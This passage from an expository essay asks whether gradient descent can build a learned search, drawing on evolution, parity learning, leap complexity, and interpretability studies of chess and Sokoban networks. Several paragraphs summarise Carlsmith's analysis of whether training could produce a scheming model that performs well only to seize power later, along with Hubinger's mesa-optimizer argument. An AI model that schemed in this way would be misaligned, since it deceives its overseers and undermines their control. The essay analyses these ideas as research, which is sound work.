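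The reply is largely right, as a short calculation shows. Gradient descent changes each weight wᵢ by −η ∂E/∂wᵢ. If the step size η is small, the error changes by approximately

ΔE ≈ −η Σᵢ (∂E/∂wᵢ)².

Each term in the sum belongs to one weight, and no term is positive, so the change to each weight either helps by itself or has no effect. If a weight would matter only once a missing part was in place, its slope is zero and the step doesn't change it. Changing all the weights together lets a network make millions of separate improvements at once, but it doesn't pick out changes that would help only in combination. The slopes do change from step to step, so parts that are slightly useful at the start may strengthen one another later. Whether they can is a mathematical question about the network and its task.

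Blind mutation can follow much the same path. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a procedure that adds a small random number to every weight of a network and then measures the error. If the error has not risen, the procedure keeps the mutation. If the error has risen, it keeps the mutation with a probability that shrinks as the rise gets larger. In the limit of very small mutations, the weights move as they would under gradient descent with random noise added. Averaged over many runs, the noise disappears and the learning rate is

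α = βσ²/2,

where σ is the typical size of a mutation and β determines how strictly the procedure rejects harmful ones. It needs only one network, not a population.

This result makes it harder to argue that calculating a slope for every weight makes gradient descent especially bad or especially good at reaching jointly required parts. When mutations are tiny, both evolution and gradient descent depend on the local slope. But the equivalence is exact only in that limit, and Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated schemes, such as those that mutate a network's layout, don't correspond to simple gradient descent. Evolution can also make larger changes, as when the duplication of one gene gave the yeast proton pump a second working protein. Gradient descent doesn't change a network's layout and never copies a useful component in one step.

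Population genetics has its own version of the slope. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points to Lande's equation,

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄,

in which z̄ is a population's average traits, W̄ is its average fitness and G describes the heritable variation in those traits. Selection moves the population uphill in fitness, but only in directions in which its members already differ. If nobody carries a helpful variant, the population has to wait for a mutation. Gradient descent doesn't have to wait, because it can adjust any weight whose slope isn't zero. That makes it much quicker to take up an available improvement, though no better off when there isn't one.

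Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, puts both processes into one formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here θ stands for the traits or weights, f for the slope of performance, and M for a matrix that rescales movement in different directions. In natural selection, M is the variation in the population. The term b covers influences such as momentum, which keeps the weights moving in the direction of earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. Frank presents the formula as a way of dividing any change into parts, not as a hypothesis about the world, so it doesn't show which structures either process will reach. But it shows that the third premise is too strict. Researchers usually estimate the slope from a random sample of training examples and often add momentum, so a real training run can take steps that raise the error. These steps may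 carry a network across a small rise in error, but they are less likely to help if several useless parts have to appear in succession.

Slightly harmful parts are less likely to persist under gradient descent than under natural selection. Selection acts on whole organisms, so a slightly harmful part can survive for a while in an organism that is otherwise very fit, as Draper noted of precursors. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for each weight, so training tends to weaken a part that raises the error a little, however well the rest of the network performs.

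Evolution also works with many candidates at once, while training usually improves a single network. According to *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025), methods that maintain a population have an advantage where a method with one candidate might get trapped in a local optimum, a solution that every small change makes worse. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) tests recombination, the exchange of genes between agents, in a simulation of 60 agents with 12 genes each. The agents adapted for 80 generations to a rugged landscape, where a gene's value depends on other genes. The population got stuck on local optima without recombination, and it settled too early on a worse answer without a rule that preserved diversity.

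Recombination could help with jointly required parts by bringing together an A from one lineage and a B from another, but both have to survive until they meet. If A is a burden without B, its carriers dwindle even in a population that recombines, so recombination is most useful for parts that are harmless or already do something else. The simulation is also very small, and the size of its effects depends on its settings for mutation and selection. It gives some reason to think that evolution can reach combinations that a single network would miss, but no reason to think that a learned search is one of them.

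### New goals and new machinery

In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) applies the point about small steps to a change of goal. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual form of training and estimates the slope from samples of the data. He asks whether SGD could turn a model with some other goal into one that performs well in training only as a means to gaining power later.

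For example, a model might want gold coins within the current episode, a single run of a training task. Changing its goal to gold coins over all time might motivate it to score better now to get coins later. Although this change only removes a time limit, SGD can't make it in one jump. It has to make tiny changes to the weights, each of which improves the model's score. If caring about coins for slightly longer brings no extra reward, the gradient doesn't point towards the new goal, even if the full change would bring a lot.

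Carlsmith adds that the task is even harder if SGD also has to build new machinery for the reasoning, instead of just redirecting an existing "goal-achieving engine". The *Pseudomonas* that regained their flagella had the easier kind of task, since they only had to redirect a working regulator.

This distinction limits what Carlsmith's argument shows. The argument supports the third premise, that training needs a benefit at every step. But much of it concerns a model that already pursues goals, and the barrier it describes is between one goal and another. Training might be able to build the goal-pursuing machinery even if it could not give that machinery certain goals, so the argument provides no separate reason to think the machinery is out of reach.

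Carlsmith doesn't regard the barrier as decisive either. It is a relatively strong objection to stories in which training creates a goal for the sake of its later benefits, but SGD might "find a way" in a space with enough dimensions. A network has a dimension for each weight, so a model that can't improve by changing its time horizon alone might improve by changing something else at the same time.

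In *On the Origin of Samples*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2016) similarly asks whether living things contain "unevolvable elements", functional designs surrounded on all sides by designs of low fitness. Evolution could not reach such a design by adding parts to a simpler one or by removing parts, such as a scaffold, from a more complex one. Yampolskiy considers the question open. Such elements may be very rare or absent, because human DNA has about three billion base pairs, and it seems unlikely that every path through a space with so many dimensions is closed.

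Yampolskiy compares this with the finding that large neural networks get stuck in local optima less often than one might expect. Many apparent local optima are saddle points, where the error rises in some directions but falls in others. This is a good reason to expect training to keep making progress. It is a weaker reason to expect a learned search, because training may reduce the error by improving the network's rules of thumb without bringing it any closer to a search.

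### Whether training would favour a search

So far the question has been whether gradient descent can reach a learned search, not whether it would favour one over other solutions. Hubinger and colleagues give the best-known argument that it would. They call a trained network that runs a learned search a mesa-optimizer. An optimizer in their sense must run a search, so a bottle cap isn't one, even though it usefully keeps water in a bottle.

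Their main reason is that search copes well with new situations. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, but in chess most positions are new. Without search, training has to prepare rules in advance for every position the network might meet. With it, the network can work out a move for the position in front of it. Hubinger and colleagues express the trade-off as the total effort that goes into each situation:

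(P − f(x))/N + x.

P is the effort available in training, N is the number of situations that need different behaviour, and x is the effort the network puts into searching in each situation. f(x) is the effort needed to train a network that can do this much searching. Effort is measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining possibilities.

Suppose that P is 1,000 bits, and that building a search uses 500 of them but adds 20 bits in each situation. With ten situations, training without search supplies 100 bits to each, while training with search supplies 50 + 20 = 70. With a thousand situations, training supplies 1 bit to each without search and 20.5 with it. Search supplies more when there are more than 25 situations. The numbers are invented, and Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it explains why a varied task should favour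 search.

Their other reason is compression. A general procedure for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze. If training favours networks with short descriptions, it might produce the general procedure even when the training data contain only one maze.

Critics can dispute both reasons without denying that a search is reachable. A network has a fixed number of layers and limited memory for intermediate results. Every option it considers uses some of both, and more accurate rules might be a better use of them. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy* adds that search takes little code in a programming language because the language has commands for loops, whereas a network without loops has to implement each repetition separately. Hubinger and colleagues accept part of this. They expect a penalty on computing time to discourage learned search, and they conjecture that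 the smallest circuit able to solve a problem never searches.

A similar dispute concerns how strongly training rewards general procedures. *Why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent* estimates that a person uses each cortical neuron about 240 million times over fifty years, whereas a language model's neurons fire once per training example. A mutation's general usefulness is therefore tested over a whole lifetime, while an update to a network begins as an improvement on single examples. Commenters reply that training averages updates over large batches, so updates that help with only one example should matter little in the long run. They also point out that a model trained on long chains of reasoning uses its neurons many more times per example. Such training is now common among leading models, which weakens the contrast with a lifetime.

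Whether training can reach a search is a separate question. A search could be reachable but wasteful, so that training would produce better rules instead, or ideal for the task but inaccessible from every network that training visits. The unreachability argument is a claim about f(x) in the formula. If no series of small improvements leads to a search, then f(x) is larger than any realistic P, and no amount of variety in the task will compensate.

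Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a local process such as gradient descent can produce a search only if there is a path to it along which performance improves at almost every point. They add that optimization algorithms are complex enough that a significant portion of one may have to be in place before performance improves. They expect a search to be easier to reach in larger networks, which can represent more procedures, and in networks with memory, which can store intermediate results. But they don't estimate how much of a search has to be present before performance improves.

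## When small steps can find parts that work only together

For systems simpler than a learned search, researchers have calculated how long improvement takes when it requires several parts together. Population geneticists study how long a population waits for mutations that help only in combination, and computer scientists study how long training takes to find inputs that matter only in combination. In both fields, the time depends less on how many parts the finished system needs than on how the incomplete sets perform.

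### The wait for several mutations

Suppose a new function requires three particular mutations. *Evolutionary Population Genetics* (2022), a textbook chapter, gives approximate rates for different kinds of intermediate. In a population of N organisms with two copies of each gene, a mutation that helps by itself appears and takes hold at a rate of 4Nμs per generation, where μ is its mutation rate and s its advantage. Three such mutations can follow one another, and their waiting times simply add up. If every incomplete set lowers fitness by c, a complete set of d mutations takes hold at a rate of

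4N × d! × (μ/c)ᵈ⁻¹ × μs.

Carriers of a harmful mutation die out after about 1/c generations, and the other mutations have to appear in that time, so the mutation rate, already tiny, is raised to the power d.

Harmless intermediates fall between these extremes. Durrett and Schmidt (2008), in *Waiting for two mutations*, compare the number of carriers of a harmless mutation to a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The number usually drops to zero quickly, but occasionally it climbs for a long time first. A large family of carriers then has many chances to produce the next mutation. The chance that a first mutation leads to a second before its family dies out is about √μ, or roughly 1 in 30,000 if the mutation rate μ is one in a billion. The second mutation can therefore arrive while the first is still rare, a process called stochastic tunnelling.

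The table applies the chapter's formulas to three mutations in a population of 100 million, with μ at one in a billion and all advantages and disadvantages at one per cent.

| Effect of an incomplete set | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| Each mutation helps as it arrives | About 750 generations, plus up to 10,000 while the mutations spread |
| No effect | About 18 million generations |
| Harmful | About 4 × 10¹⁵ generations |

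For an organism with a hundred generations a year, these waits are about a century, 180,000 years and 40 trillion years. The first estimate is somewhat too short, because helpful mutations in different lineages compete with one another, but competition can't lengthen that wait enough to match the other two.

Recombination can bring the parts together, but its benefit is limited because it also breaks up complete sets while they are rare. The chapter puts its benefit at well under a factor of ten when the intermediates are harmless. When they are harmful, frequent recombination can almost prevent the complete set from spreading.

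### Behe and Snoke against Lynch

In 2004 Behe and the physicist David Snoke modelled the worst of these cases, in which the spare copy of a duplicated gene has to acquire several specific amino acid changes, each of which would damage the original protein. They concluded that this would require unrealistically large populations or unrealistically long times.

A year later, the evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch replied in *Simple evolutionary pathways to complex proteins* (2005), arguing that the result came from unwarranted assumptions. He kept the rule that a new function brings no benefit until two changes are both present, but he treated the first change as harmless, since most proteins tolerate substitutions at tens to hundreds of positions. He also allowed the function to arise at any of several sites in the protein.

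Sandwalk's *Waiting for multiple mutations* (2015), a blog post about the exchange, compares Behe and Snoke's model with Lynch's. In a population of one million, Behe and Snoke's model takes about 10 billion generations to establish a two-part function. Lynch's takes about 100 million generations with two suitable sites and about one million with fifty. These figures show that the number of suitable sites matters about as much as whether the intermediates are treated as neutral, although Behe and Snoke attributed all of Lynch's objections to his treating them as neutral.

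Their reply also narrowed their conclusion. They wrote that they had ruled out only their own model, and that their original article had suggested looking at other pathways, including "selection of intermediate states". Neither model included a first change that was useful by itself, so the exchange concerned only the lower two rows of the table and has little bearing on a co-option route in which each stage is useful to the cell.

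Lynch's reply doesn't mean that jointly required mutations arise easily in every population. Durrett and Schmidt considered a pair of mutations in which one destroys a binding site, a short stretch of DNA where a protein attaches to control a gene, and the other creates a new site nearby. They estimated a wait of a few million years in fruit flies but more than 100 million in humans, whose effective population is much smaller. Defenders of intelligent design cite the human figure, which fairly illustrates how slow even two steps can be. But the figure is for one particular pair of mutations, and evolution seldom depends on getting a specific pair.

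The wait also depends on how exact the result has to be. In *Waiting for regulatory sequences to appear* (Durrett and Schmidt, 2007), a specific eight-letter binding site takes an average of 650 million years to appear in a stretch of human DNA that starts with no close match. If seven correct letters out of eight are enough, the average falls to about 60,000 years. A thousand random letters already contain about four places where six of the eight match, so a single correct mutation in any of them is enough to make seven. Much of Behe's case therefore depends on what Draper called irreducible specificity, the claim that a looser fit would not work at all.

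Bacteria crossed a small gap of this kind in an experiment that has followed twelve cultures of *E. coli* for more than 40,000 generations. One culture began to feed on citrate, and *Evolutionary Population Genetics* describes how researchers revived frozen ancestors to find the steps. The first mutation gave the cells a very weak ability to use citrate, possibly too weak for selection to act on. While that mutation was still rare, a second one in the same lineage greatly increased citrate uptake, and the pair then spread through the culture.

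### Rewarding the steps or only the result

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) calculates how far credit for partial success can shorten a search. A lock has 23 wheels, each with 26 letters, and opens at one phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second and learns only whether the lock has opened will need about 10²⁵ years. If a second lock holds each correct letter in place, finding the phrase takes about ten minutes, even when the letters have to be found in a fixed order. The fixed order adds little time because the total still grows only in proportion to the length of the phrase. But the second lock is designed to give credit for every correct letter, so the example doesn't show where such credit would come from in nature.

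*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment that varied the credit given to digital organisms. These are computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for computing time. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs, each 50 instructions long, that could copy themselves but do nothing else useful. A program that performed a logical operation on 32-bit strings received extra computing time and so multiplied faster. The hardest of the nine operations, EQU, marks the positions at which two strings agree. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

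| Operations rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler operations | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven simpler operations | 124 of 360 |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The middle row covers all 36 ways of withholding one or two of the simpler rewards. EQU evolved at least once under each of them, so no single reward was essential. The populations in the last row never evolved EQU, even though they produced more variants, about 21 million each on average against 12 million in the first row. Finding 0 in 50 doesn't prove that EQU was impossible, but if the chance per population had been above 6 per cent, the researchers would probably have seen it at least once.

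EQU was irreducibly complex by Behe's test. In one population that Lenski and colleagues studied closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of these destroyed the ability. The last step to EQU was a single mutation. Of the 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler operations, which is why selection had kept them.

Some of the steps were harmful. In that population, the mutation just before EQU appeared had cut the program's fitness by more than half, yet EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that mutation. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation in this way. Selection does not have to favour every step, provided the useless or harmful ones are few and the next benefit is close.

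Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that could evolve from simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. Their reply is a sound defence of the theory, and the bottom row supports it. But the researchers chose which functions to reward, and only evidence about bacteria can show whether the ancestors of the flagellum had comparable rewards.

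Graham, Christensen and Oppacher (2007), in *A Simple Genetic Algorithm for Reducible Complexity*, obtained irreducible systems by gradually raising the standard instead. Their programs placed boxes on a board to guide a ball and collect points, and a rising penalty increased the number of points a design needed to survive. By generation 1,000, about 90 per cent of the surviving designs had at least five parts and failed if any part was removed. Parts that were optional under an easy standard became necessary under a harder one, much as in Muller's argument. This result is partly expected, because a design that only just passes will often fail when it loses any part.

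### Parity

Computer scientists study a learning problem that resembles the experiment with EQU alone. A network receives a string of bits, each on or off. Only a few of the bits are relevant, and the input doesn't mark which ones. The network has to determine whether the number of relevant bits that are on is odd or even, a property called parity.

Suppose there are three relevant bits and the network has found two of them. If both are on, the answer is "odd" when the third is on and "even" when it is off. With random inputs, the third bit is on half the time, so the network is right half the time, no better than guessing. The same holds for every other setting of the two bits, and for a network that has found nine relevant bits out of ten. The bits are jointly required parts in the strictest sense, because no incomplete set does better than guessing.

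With 30 inputs, the number of possible sets of three relevant bits is

30! / (3! × 27!) = 4,060,

and the number of possible sets of ten is

30! / (10! × 20!) = 30,045,015.

A computer can check thirty million sets quickly, but the number grows fast. With 100 inputs there are about 17 trillion sets of ten.

Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so 25 examples are enough to reduce thirty million candidates to one or two. You can find the answer quickly by treating each example as an equation in odd and even numbers and solving the equations together by ordinary algebra. But parity is hard for a learner that has to improve its score step by step, as gradient descent does.

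### Why averages reveal so little

Computer scientists prove this kind of difficulty with the statistical-query model, in which a learner can query only averages over the examples, such as how often a certain bit agrees with the right answer. Each average comes with an error of up to τ. Gradient descent works in much the same way, because the slope for each weight is an average over training examples.

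If we write "off" as +1 and "on" as −1, the parity of a set of bits is simply their product. Over random inputs, the parities of any two different sets have a correlation of exactly zero, even if the sets share nine bits out of ten. Now take any quantity q that a learner might compare with the right answer, scaled so that its average square is 1. Then

Σ (correlation of q with the parity of S)² ≤ 1,

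where the sum runs over every set S of inputs. At most 1/τ² sets can therefore have a correlation with q larger than τ. If τ is 0.1, one query can rule out at most 100 sets, and finding ten relevant bits among thirty takes about 300,000 queries. More precise queries rule out more sets, but estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples. The number of queries multiplied by the number of examples behind each one stays at roughly thirty million or more.

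These lower bounds assume that the averages are noisy. In principle, a network designed for the purpose can avoid them by training on single examples with very precise arithmetic, but ordinary networks aren't designed that way.

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant applied the same reasoning to natural selection in *Evolvability* (2009). In his model, an organism's fitness depends on how often its responses to its surroundings match the ideal ones. In each generation, selection tests a limited number of mutants on a limited number of experiences and keeps an improvement if it finds one. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process reliably comes close to the ideal within a number of generations that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Because fitness in this model is an average, a statistical-query learner can learn anything that is evolvable. Such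 a learner cannot learn parity when the number of relevant bits can grow with the number of inputs, so parity is not evolvable in that case.

Valiant also proved that, with random inputs, evolution can reach a function that is on only when all the relevant bits are on. Like parity, this function needs every relevant bit, but an organism that has found one of them already does better, because it can correctly answer "off" whenever that bit is off. Needing every bit is therefore not what makes parity hard to evolve. Parity is hard because finding only some of its bits gives no advantage.

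### Progress that the error doesn't show

Neural networks learn parity when the number of relevant bits, k, is small. Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained several kinds of network on parity problems. On small problems with n inputs, the number of training steps needed grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, close to the statistical-query limit. The error stayed flat for most of training and then dropped suddenly.

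Barak and colleagues showed that gradient descent gradually strengthens the weights on the relevant inputs, long before they are strong enough to change the network's answers noticeably. The network therefore does not find the right bits by wandering at random, although such a curve makes it look that way. A unit that responds to many inputs at once, for example by switching on when most of them are on, correlates very slightly with the parity of many different sets. This makes the average slope a little steeper for the relevant inputs than for the others, so gradient descent can favor them from the start.

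So an incomplete set of the relevant bits is no help to someone who knows only those bits and has to guess, but it slightly helps a network that responds faintly to every input. Training can therefore be making progress even while the error curve is flat. With n inputs and k relevant bits, the difference in slope shrinks roughly as 1/n⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ᐟ². For 30 inputs, ignoring constant factors, it is about one part in 30 with three relevant bits and one part in four million with ten.

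### Staircases and leaps

A small change to the target makes the same three bits much easier to find. Instead of x₁x₂x₃, which is the parity of three bits, let the network learn

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The table gives the lowest mean squared error a network can reach when it uses only some of the bits. The middle row shows Valiant's kind of function, whose output is also written as +1 or −1.

| Target | No bits | x₁ | x₁ and x₂ | All three |
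|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether all three bits are on | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, x₁ is useful from the start. The second bit, x₂, is useless by itself because it leaves the error at 3, but it becomes useful once the network has x₁. The third becomes useful once the network has the other two.

A toy model shows how the slopes change. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₁w₂x₁x₂ + w₁w₂w₃x₁x₂x₃, so that its error is

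E = (1 − w₁)² + (1 − w₁w₂)² + (1 − w₁w₂w₃)².

If all three weights start at 0.01, the error falls at a rate of about 2 as w₁ increases, 0.02 as w₂ increases and 0.0002 as w₃ increases, so gradient descent raises w₁ first. When w₁ is near 1, the rate for w₂ rises to about 2, and when w₂ is also near 1, the rate for w₃ does too. For parity alone, only the last term of E remains, so all three rates start at 0.0002. The toy model understates the difficulty of parity because it begins with the right inputs already picked out.

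Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turn the idea into a measure called leap complexity. They write the target as a sum of products, which a learner takes up one at a time. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one step requires, using the order that makes this number smallest. It is 1 for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. It is 2 for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, because x₂ and x₃ have to come in together, and 3 for x₁x₂x₃.

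Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, when a target depends on only a few of d inputs, the training time grows as

d^max(leap, 2),

apart from logarithmic factors. With 1,000 inputs, this scales as a million for a leap of 1 or 2, a billion for a leap of 3, and 10¹⁵ for a leap of 5. They proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks and a certain class of functions, with normally distributed inputs and some technical conditions on the training. In their account, the network lingers near one saddle point until it picks up the next group of inputs, and then moves on to another.

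A staircase of this kind with ten products and ten relevant bits still has a leap of 1, so the difficulty depends on the size of the largest group that has to appear together, not on the total number of parts. The digital organisms fit this pattern loosely. Withholding one or two rewards removed a few steps and lowered the success rate from 46 to 34 per cent, whereas withholding all eight left one very large leap.

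### Making the missing steps useful

A parity target has no intermediate steps of its own, but training can supply them. The simplest way is to change the examples. Suppose ten of thirty bits are relevant, and in the first examples each bit is on only 5 per cent of the time. Usually, at most one relevant bit is on. The answer is "odd" about 69 per cent of the time when a given relevant bit is on and about 31 per cent when it is off, while an irrelevant bit makes no difference. The network can now find the relevant bits one at a time, considering thirty possibilities instead of thirty million combinations, and then move on to ordinary examples. This planned order of examples is called a curriculum, and it does not change the function to be learned.

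A curriculum can also arise without anyone planning it. In *Progressive Distillation Induces an Implicit Curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network on parity and had a second learn from its outputs. The second network learned faster when it also learned from the outputs of half-trained versions of the first, because those outputs contained traces of the individual relevant bits that the fully trained version's outputs no longer had.

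Step-by-step reasoning is another way to break up the leap. The network can compute the parity of ten bits in nine stages, each time multiplying two bits or earlier results. With thirty inputs, there are at most 703 possible pairs at each stage, or at most about 6,300 over all nine. Kim and Suzuki (2025), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a simple transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update if training grades every intermediate result and supplies the correct earlier ones. They also proved that without any such grading, gradient-based training needs a very large number of steps.

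A model can sometimes learn to produce intermediate results without being graded on them. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied training texts in which most examples gave only the parity and a few worked it out in full. A model that learned to imitate this mixture occasionally wrote out the steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, then made the worked solutions more common because they were right more often. The original texts had to contain some worked solutions, because reinforcement learning strengthened an ability the model had already begun to learn by imitation.

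Each of these methods makes an incomplete set useful for something training rewards, such as solving an easier example, matching another network's output or producing the next line of a worked solution, even though the set still doesn't help answer an ordinary parity question. Gradient descent follows the slope regardless of what produces it, just as selection kept Lenski's instructions because they served simpler operations. Chatterjee and colleagues' result about duplicated genes has the same basis, because the cell has already solved a similar problem and so has a gene close to the target.

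Whether small steps can find such parts therefore depends on whether some partial combination already improves the score, for any reason. The improvement must be large enough to stand out from the noise, and the remaining gaps must be small enough to cross. To show that training cannot reach a learned search, one would have to show that no partial combination lowers the error on anything in the training data, or that every route still contains a step too large to make in the time available. Showing that a generator without an evaluator solves no mazes is not enough.

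## Whether trained networks build search from parts they already have

The co-option reply needs both an example of learned search and evidence that the parts of the search were useful before they worked together. Researchers have found the clearest examples of learned search in networks that play games, but the best evidence about earlier uses comes from language models.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

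In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers can fit a line to the examples in their input by running something close to gradient descent as they process it. A result of this kind led the LessWrong author to temporarily withdraw the argument from loops. But this procedure has no options to compare. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues add that fitting a line to data isn't agentic behaviour.

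Search is more useful to a network in chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a human-written search program. The researchers used only the network, which picks a move in one pass through 15 layers and still earns a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version of it doesn't.

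The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for instance with one piece missing, and then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original. If this spoils the network's answer, the square held information that the answer depended on. About two-thirds of the way through the network, one of the most important squares was the one where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. On average, replacing its numbers reduced the odds of the correct move enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into 13 per cent. Replacing those of the most sensitive other square, excluding squares directly involved in the first move or the alteration, would have reduced it only to about 37 per cent. A simple classifier also predicted the player's second move from the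 internal numbers with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained copy of the network.

A search has to compare several lines of play, not just look ahead along one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares lines, but Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that it does. Cruz also found evidence that Leela can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot between positions.

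Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In a tournament between these versions, the rating rose from 351 with no layers to 993 with six and 2268 with all fifteen. Part of the computation thus gives better moves than no computation. But a truncated network isn't an earlier stage of training, just as a flagellum with a deleted gene isn't an ancestor of the modern flagellum.

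Leela's network also had unusually detailed feedback. It learned to match the preferences of the search program, which had already compared the moves, so training graded it on how much attention the program gave to every move as well as on wins and losses. The result shows that gradient descent can build look-ahead with such feedback, but it is weaker evidence of what gradient descent can do with wins and losses alone.

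### Plans in a Sokoban player

Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, provides stronger evidence. One careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 250 million moves by reinforcement learning. They gave it neither a simulator of the game nor a planning procedure. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, using the same weights each time.

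The researchers looked for plans by training simple classifiers on the numbers the network stores for each square. The classifiers were trained to predict whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction, and to do the same kind of thing for the player's path. They did far better than classifiers given only the board, so the network had computed much of this information itself.

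The predicted moves join up into routes from boxes to targets. During its repeated passes, the network extends several routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels it starts with an obvious route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves at the start, the routes became more accurate.

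Bush and colleagues then altered the plans. They designed 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally chooses the short one. The researchers added number patterns that the classifiers associated with never using the short route and with starting on the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long path in 98.8 per cent of the levels and pushed the box the long way in 80.6 per cent. With random patterns of similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. The planned routes therefore influence the network's moves.

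Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights of a similar network to find out how it builds its routes. Its memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number per square. They found that 59 channels hold planned routes. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier moves cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. All four parts that the unreachability argument requires have a counterpart in this network:

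| Part of a search | What does the job in the Sokoban network |
|---|---|
| Model of outcomes | Weights that mark the square a push would lead to, and signals that rule out moves into walls |
| Generator of options | The same weights, which extend routes from boxes and targets |
| Evaluator tied to a goal | Positive values that spread from targets, and negative values that spread back from obstacles |
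| Link from result to action | Connections through which the strongest route suppresses its rivals, and channels that pass on its next move |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. That label is disputable, because Hubinger and colleagues require an explicitly represented objective, and this network's scoring is spread through the weights that build the routes. The researchers also couldn't explain 21 of the channels. But the network generates routes, drops those that fail and acts on the strongest, which is enough to count as a learned search. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained separately, so the result isn't specific to one training run.

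The unreachability argument also treats the generator and the evaluator as separate parts that have to come together. In the Sokoban network, the weights that extend a promising route also pass back a signal when a route is blocked, so the generator already included much of the evaluator. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, because stronger weights can sustain longer routes. Gradient descent can change the strength of these weights gradually, and even weak weights that extend a route by only two squares would plausibly help whenever a box is two squares from its target.

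Nobody has shown that training followed this path. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million moves for the first 50 million. The more accurately they could read a copy's plans, the more extra levels it tended to solve when given extra time to compute. The plans and their benefit therefore developed together, but this doesn't show which weights formed first or whether any had an earlier use. The network started from random weights, with no existing skills to reuse, so any co-option must have happened during training.

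The argument from loops also doesn't apply to a network that runs through its layers repeatedly. Bush and colleagues report further evidence of planning in a ResNet, which passes through its layers only once. The ResNet still applies the same weights at every square of the board, which suits a puzzle that works the same way everywhere. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment without that structure.

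### Search on larger graphs

Transformers have had more trouble with a task that looks simpler. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes small transformers trained to find routes through a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. Given a start and a goal, they had to name the next point on a route to the goal. In randomly generated graphs, the goal was usually only one or two steps away, and transformers trained on them did badly on longer routes. When the researchers made short and long searches equally common and removed clues that allowed shortcuts, a six-layer transformer learned to solve almost any graph of up to 41 points.

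The successful transformer stores, for each point, a list of other points reachable from it. Each layer joins overlapping lists. If point 3 is on the list for point 1, and point 5 is on the list for point 3, the layer can add point 5 to the list for point 1. The distance covered can double with each layer, so n layers can search up to about 2ⁿ steps ahead. The transformer doesn't need a loop because it searches from all the points at once instead of following one route after another.

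The researchers trained 14 eight-layer transformers for each graph size, each on 236 million examples. The share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew, and larger transformers were no more reliable. The researchers also trained transformers to explore a graph step by step, as one would in written reasoning. Three or four layers were then enough, but larger graphs were still harder.

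These failures show that search can be hard for a network to learn, but not that it is impossible. On small graphs, transformers did learn to search when they were trained on better examples. Those examples probably helped in the same way as the easier examples in the parity experiments, since a transformer that can search two steps ahead already gets some answers right, and one that can search three steps ahead gets more. The researchers thought that much larger models, a planned order of examples, or transformers that reuse their layers might do better.

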